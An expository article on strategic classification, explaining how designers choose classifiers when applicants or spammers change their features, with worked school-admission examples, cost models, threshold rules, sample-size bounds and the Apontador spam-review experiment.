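# Strategic classification: training classifiers against an agent's best response

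## Why people game classifiers and what a robust classifier is meant to do

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies how an organisation should choose a classifier when people change the data about themselves to get a better decision. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as applicants to admit and applicants to turn away. Banks, employers, schools and welfare agencies now use automated classifiers, and some applicants who know how a classifier works will change what it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and its standard model. Some later authors prefer the name "incentive-aware machine learning".

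Hardt and colleagues open with the example of the number of books in a child's home. Studies have found that this number correlates strongly with success at school, so a school could in theory use it to help identify promising pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy a few hundred and leave them unread, which does not make their child a better pupil.

Suppose that 100 families own many books and 80 of their children do well, while another 100 families own few books and 40 of their children do well. A school that studies its past pupils will correctly learn to prefer children from homes with many books. Then it announces the rule, and the families with few books buy more. Now all 200 homes have many books, but still only 120 of the 200 children will do well. A child from a home with many books has a 60 per cent chance of doing well, which is the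 same as the rate for all the children, so counting books no longer helps the school choose.

Gaming a classifier is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Hardt and colleagues put it more generally: "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." Gaming causes trouble in machine learning because classifiers are trained on the assumption that future cases will resemble the training data. Statistical methods for changing populations usually assume that the change comes from outside and that a given set of features keeps its meaning. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that gaming also breaks the assumption about meaning, because the rule itself gives people a reason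 to acquire the features and so changes what the features are evidence of.

The same authors give real examples. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided eligibility for a benefit programme, manipulation of it reached 7 per cent of the country's National Health and Social Security budget. Elsewhere, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, to look poorer. Lenders in many developing countries score borrowers on how they use their mobile phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limit. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for conduct that stays within the rules, but their model treats a lie, such as hiding a television, the same way as an honest act, such as buying books. Both are changes of features that have a cost.

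### The basic terms

The features are the facts that go into the classifier, such as a test score, a count of books, or the words of an email. The true label is what the designer wants to know but cannot observe when making the decision, such as whether an applicant is qualified. The classifier guesses the label from the features, and its accuracy is the share of the whole population for whom the guess is right. The designer cannot examine the whole population, so she works from a training sample, a limited number of people (former pupils, say) whose features and true labels she knows. Learning means using the sample to pick a rule that will also be accurate for people outside it.

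The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the designer publishes a classifier and cannot revise it afterwards. Each person then makes a best response, presenting the features that leave them best off after subtracting the cost of changing. A designer who can foresee these responses chooses the classifier that works best once people have responded, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither side could gain by changing its own move while the other's stays fixed, so it suits situations where both sides move at once.

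### From spam filters to applicants

The spam example is older than the school admissions one. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. The filter was naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word as though the words were independent. In one experiment the spammer could only add words. Each added word lowered his utility by 1 and each message that got through raised it by 20, so he could add about twenty words to a message before the effort outweighed the gain. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer did nothing and all 481 once he added words. A filter designed with his strategy in mind missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages.

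Those figures are a best case. The spammer in the experiment believed he faced the ordinary filter, while the new filter's designers knew exactly how he would pick his words. Each side also knew the other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a later review, criticizes the work that built on theirs for never dropping this assumption.

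When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, the contest never settled. The innocent-looking words the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter counted them as evidence of spam. The spammer then dropped them, they stopped being a sign of spam, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, replaced the turn-taking with a model in which the learner commits to a classifier first and the adversary responds. A spammer can probe a filter, so they considered it safer to assume that he knows how it works than to assume that neither side knows the other's move. They also allowed the two sides' aims to conflict without being exact opposites. A fraudster wants profit, while a mail provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail.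 They tested their method on four collections of email, and two of its three versions did better overall than standard methods that ignore the adversary. The advantage nearly disappeared on the collection that covered the shortest period, which Brückner and Scheffer attributed to training and test messages that were almost alike. This is what one would expect if the advantage comes from anticipating change.

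Hardt and colleagues kept the commitment but changed the players. Their description of the early work as zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss, does not quite fit Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game, which gave each side its own payoffs. The clearer difference is that only spammers could alter their messages in that game. In college admissions, qualified and unqualified applicants all want to get in and can change their features, and the college is glad when the qualified ones succeed. Brückner and Scheffer had already moved partway toward this setting, since their "data generator" included honest senders as well as spammers. In their experiments, the modeled honest senders changed very little, about three words per message even when the penalty for changes was lowest, compared with about 32 for spam.

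*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) captures the contrast with one number per person, which measures how strongly that person prefers the positive label. The model of Hardt and colleagues is the case where everyone has the same positive number, and the adversarial problem of the security literature is the case where everyone prefers the opposite of their true label. Real populations can be more mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could work from home and had paid leave often wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred not to have one, because a positive result could cost them their wages.

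The other change is that Hardt and colleagues define success over the whole population from which the training sample comes, whereas Brückner and Scheffer computed their equilibrium on the sample itself. Brückner and Scheffer's designer minimises errors on the training messages as the sender would rewrite them, which in their tests meant 400 messages at a time. Hardt and colleagues have to prove that a rule chosen on a few hundred cases will do nearly as well on people the designer has never met, after those people have responded to it. Ordinary learning theory gives guarantees of this kind for people who don't change in response to the rule.

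### What "unconstrained" and "manipulation-proof" mean

In this model, a person choosing a best response knows the rule and can present any features, limited only by the cost of changing them. Other models restrict which changes are possible. In one of the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer could replace a word only with one of its dictionary synonyms. Some later work uses a manipulation graph, which lists, for each set of features, the others that a person with those features can reach.

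The assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because a high enough cost has the same effect as a ban. If acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, nobody will make a change that costs more than 2, so a date of birth can be treated as a feature that anyone may change at a cost of 1,000. Requiring the designer to know the costs is more demanding. Björkegren and colleagues observe that economists often avoid this problem by keeping only features with a theoretical link to the outcome. In effect, this treats the kept features as impossible to manipulate and the discarded ones as free to manipulate, when most behaviour lies somewhere in between.

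The assumption that people fully know the rule is less realistic. In her survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) accepts it for studying what is possible in the worst case but calls it far from the truth, since people seldom know the whole rule used to judge them. She traces the assumption to the Stackelberg framework, in which the leader announces its move by definition.

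Björkegren and colleagues use "manipulation-proof" to mean that decisions remain good under manipulation. The "strategy-robust" learning of Hardt and colleagues has a similar goal, which is accuracy close to the best that any published rule could reach after everyone has responded. Many people may still manipulate under such a rule. "Manipulation-proof" is therefore easy to misread, because in economics a "strategy-proof" procedure is usually one in which nobody gains by misrepresenting themselves.

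Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more are qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point and makes nobody better qualified, and acceptance is again worth 2 more than rejection. If the school accepts everyone who presents a score of at least 5, applicants between 3 and 5 will raise their scores to 5. They make up a fifth of all applicants and are all unqualified, so admitting them lowers the school's accuracy from 100 to 80 per cent. If the school requires a 7 instead, applicants above 5 can reach it for less than 2 and applicants below 5 cannot. The school then accepts exactly the qualified applicants, and its accuracy returns to 100 per cent. However, applicants between 5 and 7 now have to bear the cost of raising their scores. If they didn't raise them, the school would reject them and its accuracy would be only 80 per cent.

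Strategy-robustness is also a relative standard: it means the best result available under manipulation, which can be poor. If the cost falls to 0.1 per point, an applicant with a score of 0 can present a 10 for a total cost of 1, so everyone can reach any bar the school could set. Admitting everyone and rejecting everyone are each right half the time, and both count as strategy-robust because no published rule does better.

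People manipulate their features only when they come up for a decision, so the training sample is assumed to be clean. Sundaram and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and Dalvi and colleagues had listed it among their assumptions. It distinguishes strategic classification from attacks that plant false examples in the training data to corrupt the next classifier, and from work on people who misreport their labels. The condition is easy to satisfy if the sample predates the rule, but a school does not satisfy it by training its new rule on last year's applicants, who were already buying books. The basic model also holds the true label fixed, so it does not cover a pupil who responds to an entrance test by learning the subject.

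### Why not keep the rule secret?

The usual defence against gaming is to keep the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues mention credit scoring, where firms cite the danger of manipulation as a reason for confidentiality, but they doubt that secrecy can last. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work out how they operate by watching whom they accept. The law also requires disclosure in some public uses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that process their data.

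Björkegren and colleagues call secrecy combined with regular retraining the "industry approach". They add that retraining helps only if the organisation finds out that people have gamed the old rule, and a social media platform may need years to discover that someone has exploited the way it ranks posts. The cycle of retraining and renewed gaming may also never settle, as the alternating spam filter showed in 2004.

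A rule that stays accurate when everyone knows it would make secrecy unnecessary. Hardt and colleagues hoped that in certain cases their analysis would lead to public classifiers about as good as secret ones. They allowed that in other cases it might show that good performance requires secrecy. The number of books a family owns may well be such a case. Parents can buy books they never read for next to nothing, so once they know that a school counts books, the number is of little use to the school.

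## Stating the game and computing the best response

Hardt and colleagues call the designer "Jury" and the people she judges "Contestant". Four things are fixed before either of them moves:

- X, the population, which lists every possible set of features (a "feature vector");
- D, a probability distribution that gives how common each feature vector is;
- h, the true labelling, which marks each feature vector +1 (qualified) or −1 (unqualified);
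- c, the cost function, where c(x, x′) is what a person with true features x pays to present x′.

The designer knows all four. She publishes a classifier f, which marks each feature vector +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then chooses a response Δ, where Δ(x) stands for the features that a person with true features x presents. The designer's payoff is her accuracy once people have responded:

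Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))], with x drawn from D.

She applies f to the presented features, but the label she is trying to match belongs to the true ones. Contestant's payoff is the average outcome minus the average cost:

E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))].

Treating the whole population as one player is equivalent to letting each person choose her own best response. The school in this model has no fixed number of places, so nobody's move changes anyone else's outcome or costs, and the average payoff is highest when each person maximizes her own. To do that, she needs to know only f, c and her own features.

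The strategic optimum is the highest accuracy that any published classifier can reach:

OPT = max over f of Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))].

The response Δ depends on f, so the designer cannot compute it once and then search for the best classifier. Checking every classifier is feasible only for tiny populations, because even 20 feature vectors can be classified in more than a million ways. Many later versions of the game, including the one Podimata sets out, therefore look for the best rule within a chosen family, such as linear rules, though that rule may fall short of OPT.

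If applicants never changed their features, the designer could publish h and classify everyone correctly, because h depends only on the features. Any shortfall of OPT from 100 per cent is therefore due to gaming. Assuming that the features determine the label is a simplification. Among the families who owned many books, some children did well and others did not, so the number of books alone could not determine the label. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, allow for such cases by giving each feature vector a probability of being qualified.

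### The response rule

Suppose that keeping one's true features is free, so that c(x, x) = 0. A person whom f already accepts gets 1 by staying, and since costs are never negative she cannot do better. A person whom f rejects gets −1 by staying. If she moves to another rejected vector she still gets −1, less whatever the move cost. If she moves to an accepted vector x′ she gets 1 − c(x, x′), which is more than −1 exactly when c(x, x′) is less than 2. So the best response is:

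- if f(x) = +1, stay at x;
- if f(x) = −1, find the accepted vector x′ that is cheapest to reach, move there if it costs less than 2, and otherwise stay at x.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) writes the same rule as a search for the lowest-cost accepted point whose cost is below 2. The search has no solution for people who are too far away, so the paper adds a check that leaves them where they started. A formula gives the answer when f is linear and the cost is a squared distance, but the paper can only approximate it when f is a neural network.

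The rule also needs a convention for ties. Someone whose move would cost exactly 2 gains nothing by moving, and Hardt and colleagues assume that she stays. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, assume that she moves, and Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, also settle ties in favour of acceptance. If several accepted vectors share the lowest cost, she may choose any of them without affecting the designer's accuracy.

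The convention for indifferent applicants affects almost nobody when scores are continuous, but it can shift the best bar when scores are whole numbers. Suppose equal numbers of applicants score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, those with 5 or more are qualified, each extra point costs 1, and admission is worth 2. If indifferent applicants stay put, a bar of 6 separates the two groups perfectly, because reaching it costs applicants with a 5 only 1 but would cost those with a 4 the full 2. If indifferent applicants move, those with a 4 also reach 6, so the school needs a bar of 7.

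### The example in figures

Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and let c(x, x′) = max(0, x′ − x), so that raising a score has a cost of 1 per point and lowering it has no cost. If the bar is 5, an applicant with a 4 raises her score by 1 point and gets a payoff of 0, which is better than the −1 she would get by staying at 4. An applicant with a 2 would have to raise her score by 3 points, for a payoff of −2, so she stays at 2.

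A bar of t lets in everyone whose true score is above t − 2. These scores are the bar's effective acceptance region. The school wants that region to start at 5, so its error is the distance between t − 2 and 5, as a share of the ten-point scale.

| Published bar | True scores accepted after best responses | Error if everyone best-responds | Error if nobody changes a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 3 | 20% | 0% |
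| 6 | above 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | above 5 | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | above 6 | 10% | 30% |

A bar of 7 achieves the strategic optimum of 100 per cent. The last column shows how much that result depends on gaming.

Even at the optimal bar of 7, a fifth of the applicants manipulate their scores, the same share as at 5 and at the same average cost of 1 each. Those who do so are now qualified, whereas at 5 they were unqualified. Moving the bar from 5 to 7 therefore raises the designer's payoff from 0.8 to 1. It lowers Contestant's from 0.2 to −0.2, because fewer people get in while the total cost of manipulation stays the same.

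### Stakes and information

The limit of 2 comes from scoring the outcomes +1 and −1. Ahmadi and colleagues score them 1 and 0, so their stakes are 1, and *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) leaves the stakes as a free parameter u. Doubling both the stakes and the costs changes nobody's response, so the stakes matter only relative to the costs. Together they determine how far a person can move before the cost outweighs the gain. Hardt and colleagues rescale the costs in their experiments to vary how far people are willing to move.

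In the school example, stakes of s let people climb almost s points, so the ideal bar is 5 + s. No score is higher than 10, so that bar is possible only if s is 5 or less. If acceptance were worth 8 more than rejection, even a bar of 10 would let in everyone above 2, and the strategic optimum would fall to 70 per cent. Lechner and Urner also consider stakes that differ from person to person, for example when some applicants need a loan more than others.

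In Hardt and colleagues' second version of the game, the designer knows the cost function but not D, and she learns h only for the people in her sample. She aims to publish a rule whose accuracy is within a small margin ε of OPT, the benchmark from the full-information game, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample.

The designer sees only what people present when she makes her decisions. If the bar is 7, everyone with a true score between 5 and 7 presents exactly 7, so she cannot tell a 5.1 from a 6.9. Podimata notes that, in general, a designer who knows the costs, the presented features and the true label still cannot recover the true features.

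*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) compares designers who know more or less than this. A lender may see a customer's credit score before he has a reason to change it, for instance when he asks about mortgage rates. She may see only the score he presents after learning her rule. Or she may see both scores but not know which changes he could have made, such as getting another credit card or a better-paid job.

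Cohen and colleagues point out that a learner who sees only presented features but knows which changes are possible can still gather a sample of unaltered features by temporarily accepting everyone, since nobody then has a reason to change anything. Rejecting everyone works equally well in theory, but a bank that did this would not learn which applicants would have repaid.

### What each form of cost lets people reach

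Hardt and colleagues' linear cost is max(0, α · (x′ − x)), where α lists the cost per unit of each feature. The cost is the sum of each feature's change times its unit cost, or zero if that sum is negative. They say people can raise each feature at a fixed unit cost and lower it at no cost, but under this formula, lowering one feature also offsets the cost of raising another. If a test point costs 1 and a book costs 0.1, a family can give up ten books and gain a test point at no cost. A person with features x can therefore reach any x′ for which α · x′ is less than α · x + 2.

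*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses a cost function that charges for each feature increase separately and gives no credit for decreases. If the classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, people put all their effort into the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose a school adds three times the test score to the essay mark, and a test point costs 2 while an essay point costs 0.5. Spending 1 on the test raises the total by 1.5, while spending 1 on the essay raises it by 2, so applicants work on the essay even though the test has more weight. No applicant will raise her total by more than 4. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) describes the same behaviour and adds that two features may have the same ratio of weight to cost. The designer then cannot predict which one a person will change, but if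 she knows the costs she can still predict who will get in.

A separable cost of changing features from x to x′ has the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)). In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function, so a household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50. Which x′ a person can reach at a given cost depends only on c₁(x), and someone with a higher c₁(x) can reach everything that someone with a lower one can. This orders the whole population by c₁(x), which makes the best rule easy to find.

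A metric cost behaves like a distance and has no such order. Going from x to x′ costs the same as going back, and a detour never costs less than the direct move. Each person can reach the points close to her, so two people who are far apart can each reach points that the other cannot. The symmetry does not suit every case, since hiding a television costs much less than buying one.

The most common metric costs are a constant k times some measure of distance. With straight-line distance and a linear rule, everyone within 2/k of the boundary crosses it by the shortest path. Shen and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for other measures of length. Features that are harder to change have a larger weight in the distance. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the features' different scales and the correlations between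 them.

Squared distance, which Brückner and Scheffer used for spam, is neither separable nor a metric. A move of 2 units costs 4 in one step but only 2 in two steps of 1 unit each. Geary and colleagues write that a cost should be subadditive, meaning that a detour never costs less than the direct move, but then use squared distance, which lacks this property. This matters little because people in this model make a single move. Squared distance is below 2 whenever the distance is below about 1.41, and the same is true of ordinary distance multiplied by 1.41. The same people therefore move to the same places under either cost function, although the costs they incur differ.

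*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a more general version for rules with a single threshold. For any cost that starts at zero and keeps rising with the size of the increase, people within a fixed distance below the threshold move exactly to it and everyone else stays put.

### From costs to a manipulation graph

*Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) replaces the cost function with arrows between vectors. There is an arrow from x to x′ whenever c(x, x′) is less than 2. A rejected person moves if one of her arrows leads to an accepted vector, and otherwise she stays. A rule's effective acceptance region is therefore everyone the rule accepts, plus everyone with an arrow to an accepted vector. The designer's accuracy depends only on this region, so two cost functions that produce the same arrows have the same strategic optimum.

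Lechner and Urner build their graph from costs and stakes in this way, but they also draw an arrow where the two are equal. Hardt and colleagues had already used such a graph in a proof. In their metric, different points were either 1.5 apart, where a move is always worth its cost, or 2.5 apart, where it never is. Some current work, such as *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), defines the best response directly on the graph.

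The arrows also show why the school could not avoid manipulation at the optimum. A bar of 7 in effect accepts everyone above 5. Announcing a bar of 5 instead would spare qualified applicants from having to raise their scores, but applicants between 3 and 5 would then climb to 5 and be accepted. They can reach 5, and people at 5 can reach scores just below 7, but people at 3 or 4 cannot get that far.

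Zhang and Conitzer prove that a designer can always replace a rule with one that accepts the same people and gives nobody a reason to move if and only if the arrows are transitive. Arrows are transitive if, whenever x can reach x′ and x′ can reach x″, x can also reach x″ directly. The arrows in the school example are not transitive, and the only rules there that give nobody a reason to move are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. A school that insisted on no manipulation would therefore cut its accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent.

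The graph omits the cost of each move. It shows a move that costs 0.1 and a move that costs 1.9 as identical arrows, and if the stakes change, the designer has to redraw it. The reduction also works only when there are two outcomes. Ahmadi and colleagues study designers who publish a probability of acceptance for each feature vector. A coin toss between +1 and −1 is worth 0 on average, which is 1 more than certain rejection. A person would make a move that costs 1.5 to get certain acceptance but not to get a coin toss, and a single arrow cannot represent that difference.

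### Hard limits on reach

Some changes are impossible, such as changing one's date of birth. A graph represents this by leaving out the arrow, and a cost function can do the same with an infinite cost, which Ahmadi and colleagues assign when no path leads from one feature vector to another. A finite cost of 1,000 also prevents the change when the gain from acceptance is 2, but it would stop working if acceptance became valuable enough.

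A feature that nobody can change splits the graph into pieces, one for each value of the feature, with no arrows between them. The designer can therefore choose the best rule for each piece separately. In the version of the school example where a point costs only 0.1, everyone can reach any bar, and no published rule is right more than half the time. Suppose an examination board now sends certificates directly to the school, and 80 per cent of qualified applicants hold one, compared with 30 per cent of unqualified applicants. If the school ignores the scores and accepts only certificate holders, it will classify 75 per cent of applicants correctly, however easily they can raise their scores.

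Other limits work in only one direction. In an example from Zhang and Conitzer, a bank asks customers to prove their savings with a statement. Customers can move money out before the statement date to look poorer, but they cannot look richer. If the product is a loan secured on the savings, nobody wants to look poorer, so the limit protects the bank completely. If the product is meant for people with low savings, everyone who wants it can qualify, so the bank cannot use the statements to select customers.

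Reach can also differ between people with the same features. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives each person her own set of reachable feature vectors. Suppose half the applicants at every score can raise their score by 2 points and the other half by only 1, perhaps because they cannot afford a tutor. The ideal bar is 7 for the first half and 6 for the second. A school that cannot tell the two groups apart will misjudge at least 5 per cent of all applicants, wherever it sets the bar.

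## Finding the best rule when costs are separable

Trying every classifier is rarely feasible, but Hardt and colleagues found that when costs are separable, a designer loses no accuracy by considering only rules with a single threshold. She can choose the threshold by testing a short list of candidates on her training sample.

### Which costs are separable

A separable cost has the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)), where c₂(x′) depends only on the features a person presents and c₁(x) depends only on her true features. Her cost is the difference between the two, or zero if c₁(x) is at least as large as c₂(x′). In the school example both functions are the score, so an applicant with a true score of 6 who presents a 7 has a cost of 7 − 6 = 1.

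Hardt and colleagues argue that costs are separable whenever each state has a price that does not depend on how a person reached it. This is true of books and of spam, where the price is lost income. A message that links to malware is worth much less to the spammer without the link, so removing it costs him the difference, whatever filter he is trying to pass, while adding harmless words costs him nothing.

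The definition also requires every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂. If a person's features have a c₁ value of 4, some feature vector must have a c₂ value of exactly 4, and she can present that vector at no cost. This requirement is meant to let people keep their true features at no cost, but it doesn't quite guarantee that, because the vector with the matching value need not be the person's own. The guarantee does hold when c₁ and c₂ are the same function, as in the school example, because a person's true features then have the same value under both.

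Linear costs are the special case in which both functions are the weighted total α · x. Moving at right angles to α leaves this total unchanged, so people can move any distance in those directions at no cost.

### Why a threshold is enough

Suppose the designer publishes a classifier f, which may be as complicated as she likes. Let s be the lowest price among the feature vectors that f accepts. A person gets in if she can reach some accepted vector for less than 2. Her credit lowers every price by the same amount, so the vector with price s is a cheapest accepted vector for everyone. A person with true features x can reach it for less than 2 exactly when

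c₁(x) > s − 2.

This inequality describes the effective acceptance region of f, and the only fact about f that appears in it is the number s.

We can replace f with a rule f′ that accepts every feature vector with a price of at least s. It accepts everything that f accepted and perhaps much more, but its lowest accepted price is still s, so the same people get in and the designer's accuracy is the same. She therefore only needs to find the best s, counting "reject everyone" as an infinitely high threshold.

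For example, suppose the school accepts only applicants who present a score of exactly 7 or 9. Applicants with an 8 lower their score to 7, which is free. Applicants between 5 and 7 raise theirs to 7 at a cost of less than 2, and those with a 5 or less keep their scores. The school therefore admits everyone whose original score is above 5, just as it would if it accepted any score of at least 7.

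The proof works because the same accepted vector has the lowest cost for every applicant. With a metric cost, the lowest-cost accepted vector is the one nearest to each applicant, so it can vary between applicants, and no single number can summarize the rule.

For linear costs, the replacement rule compares α · x with a threshold, so its weights are the costs of changing each feature, regardless of how well that feature predicts the label. If a test point costs 1 and a book costs 0.1, the school gives a test point ten times the weight of a book, even if books are the better predictor in its records. The training sample determines only the threshold.

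*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extended the argument to populations of several groups, each with its own separable cost function. A rule then has one lowest accepted price for each group, so the designer searches over one number per group. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it is practical only for a few groups. The designer must also know each group's costs, for example what a test point costs applicants with and without a tutor.

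### Choosing the threshold from a sample

For a designer who knows the costs but has only a sample of m people, Hardt and colleagues give a procedure that they call Algorithm 1:

1. For each person in the sample, find the highest price between her credit and her credit plus 2. This is the most expensive vector she could present without paying more than 2, and its price becomes a candidate threshold.
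2. Add an infinite threshold, which rejects everyone.
3. For each candidate s, predict that people with a credit of at least s − 2 will get in and the others will not. Count how many predictions disagree with the true labels.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

These m + 1 candidates are enough because the training error changes only when a rising threshold excludes another person in the sample. For a sample of 1,000 people, testing every candidate on everyone takes about a million comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

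Suppose the school's sample contains six former applicants. Those with scores of 2, 4 and 4.5 were unqualified, and those with 5.5, 6 and 8 were qualified. Each candidate bar is one of these scores plus 2.

| Candidate bar | Sampled scores predicted to get in | Errors out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all six | 3 |
| 6 | 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6, 8 | 2 |
| 6.5 | 4.5, 5.5, 6, 8 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 5.5, 6, 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 6, 8 | 1 |
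| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| infinite | none | 3 |

The school publishes a bar of 7.5. Only applicants above 5.5 reach it, so the school wrongly rejects those between 5 and 5.5, who are 5 per cent of all applicants. The error arises because the sample has no one between 4.5 and 5.5, so the school cannot tell where in that range qualification begins. Any bar above 6.5 and up to 7.5, including the ideal bar of 7, would have classified these six people correctly. If the school had ignored gaming and put its bar at 5, midway between the two groups, its error would have been 20 per cent.

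The calculation includes a tie at a score of exactly 5.5. Moving from 5.5 to 7.5 costs exactly 2, so under the convention of Hardt and colleagues an applicant with that score stays put and the school rejects her, but Algorithm 1 counts her as admitted. The proof rules out such ties by assuming that no move ever costs exactly 2, although in this example every candidate threshold except the infinite one creates such a move. When scores are continuous, hardly anyone has exactly 5.5, so the error remains 5 per cent.

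Ties matter more in the earlier example with whole-number scores, where the best bar is 6 if indifferent applicants keep their scores. Given a large sample, Algorithm 1 will choose 7. Qualified applicants with a 5, who make up an eleventh of all applicants, are indifferent to reaching 7 because the cost is exactly 2, so they keep their scores and the school wrongly rejects them.

### How large a sample the designer needs

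A rule that does well on the sample may do badly on everyone else. Theorem 2.3 of Hardt and colleagues limits this risk. Let H be a set of possible labellings that includes the true one, and suppose the sample size m satisfies

R_m(H) + 2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, Algorithm 1 returns a rule whose accuracy is within ε of the strategic optimum. This guarantee holds for every labelling in H simultaneously.

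R_m(H), the Rademacher complexity of H, measures how easily the labellings in H can fit random noise. Suppose we draw m people at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A labelling's score is the average of each person's label times her coin, which is 1 if the labelling matches every coin and 0 if it matches half of them. R_m(H) is the expected value, over random draws and tosses, of the highest score of any labelling in H. It is 0 if H contains only one labelling and 1 if H contains a labelling to match every possible sequence of tosses, in which case a good fit to the sample is no evidence that a labelling will do well on new people.

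The second term in the condition allows for the designer picking the best of m + 1 thresholds, since one of them may look good by luck. The third allows for an unrepresentative sample.

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every threshold is within ε/2 of its true error. Algorithm 1 chooses the threshold with the lowest training error, so that training error is at most ε/2 above the best threshold's true error. The chosen threshold's true error is at most ε/2 above its training error, and therefore at most ε above the best threshold's true error.

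If the designer cares about only one labelling, the first term is 0 and the condition no longer depends on what the labelling looks like. Even then, the condition requires a sample of about 400,000 people to come within 10 percentage points of the optimum with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and much smaller samples can do well, as the six applicants did.

The stronger guarantee, for all of H at once, is useful when people reuse the same data. Hardt and colleagues imagine an admissions board that collects records to predict academic success and later uses them to find good student-athletes. Other schools may use the same records to predict many other things. A guarantee for one labelling has a small chance of failing each time, so with enough uses some will probably fail. Covering all uses requires a larger sample. If H contains every linear rule on 15 features, a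 standard bound on R_m(H) raises the requirement in the same example to between 5 and 6 million people.

Sundaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on what they call the strategic VC dimension. For a set of rules, this is the largest number of people for whom those rules can produce every possible combination of outcomes after everyone has responded. The sample a designer needs grows in proportion to this number, apart from a term for the confidence she wants. With separable costs, and when everyone wants to be accepted, the number is at most 1 for any set of rules. This is because, of any two people, the one with the higher credit can reach everything the other can for no more money. No rule can therefore accept only the person with the lower credit, so one of the four possible combinations of outcomes is always missing.

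Their result also covers populations in which some people want to be rejected, such as workers who feared a positive COVID-19 test. The strategic VC dimension is then at most 2, as long as nobody is indifferent between the two outcomes. Indifferent people do not change their features, so a complicated rule could still sort them in complicated ways.

### Why hard labellings do not slow the method down

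In ordinary machine learning, a modest sample may contain enough information to identify a labelling even though nobody knows a fast way to find it. Algorithm 1 runs quickly even for such labellings, which Hardt and colleagues call surprising. They attribute this to people's changes to their features, which "smooth out" whatever made the labelling hard to learn.

Algorithm 1 only has to come close to the strategic optimum, which a threshold rule can always achieve when costs are separable, so it does not need to reconstruct the true labelling. Suppose applicants are qualified whenever the whole-number part of their score is odd. If nobody changed a score, the school could publish this pattern and be right every time. Once applicants respond, the school can only admit everyone above some cut-off, and no published rule is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Algorithm 1 can match that figure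 without discovering the pattern. The method is fast because it only aims for the best accuracy possible under gaming, which for some labellings is much lower than the accuracy possible without it.

### The Apontador experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users recommend places. The dataset, which Costa and colleagues had collected for their own work on spam, contains 7,076 reviews with 60 features each, and half of the reviews are labelled as spam. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 features that best separated spam from honest reviews and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1, so that one-unit changes are comparable across features.

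They then set the costs by hand. A coefficient of 1 means that a feature is somewhat costly to increase, −1 that it is somewhat costly to decrease, and 0.1 that it is cheap to increase.

| Coefficient | Features |
|---|---|
| −1 | reviews already posted on the place; the place's rating; email addresses; contact details; web links; phone numbers; numeric characters |
| 1 | followers; ratio of followers to accounts followed; two automatic text scores, SentiStrength and Combined-method |
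| 0.1 | words; distinct words; reviews posted by the user; capital letters |

The coefficients are meant to reflect a spammer's lost income more than technical difficulty. Deleting a phone number is easy, but the advertisement is worth less without it. Posting a review on a poorly rated place is also easy, but fewer people will see it. Hardt and colleagues describe the exact values as "rather arbitrary". Nobody measured what these changes cost real spammers, and the model gives honest reviewers the same costs, although they have no such income to lose.
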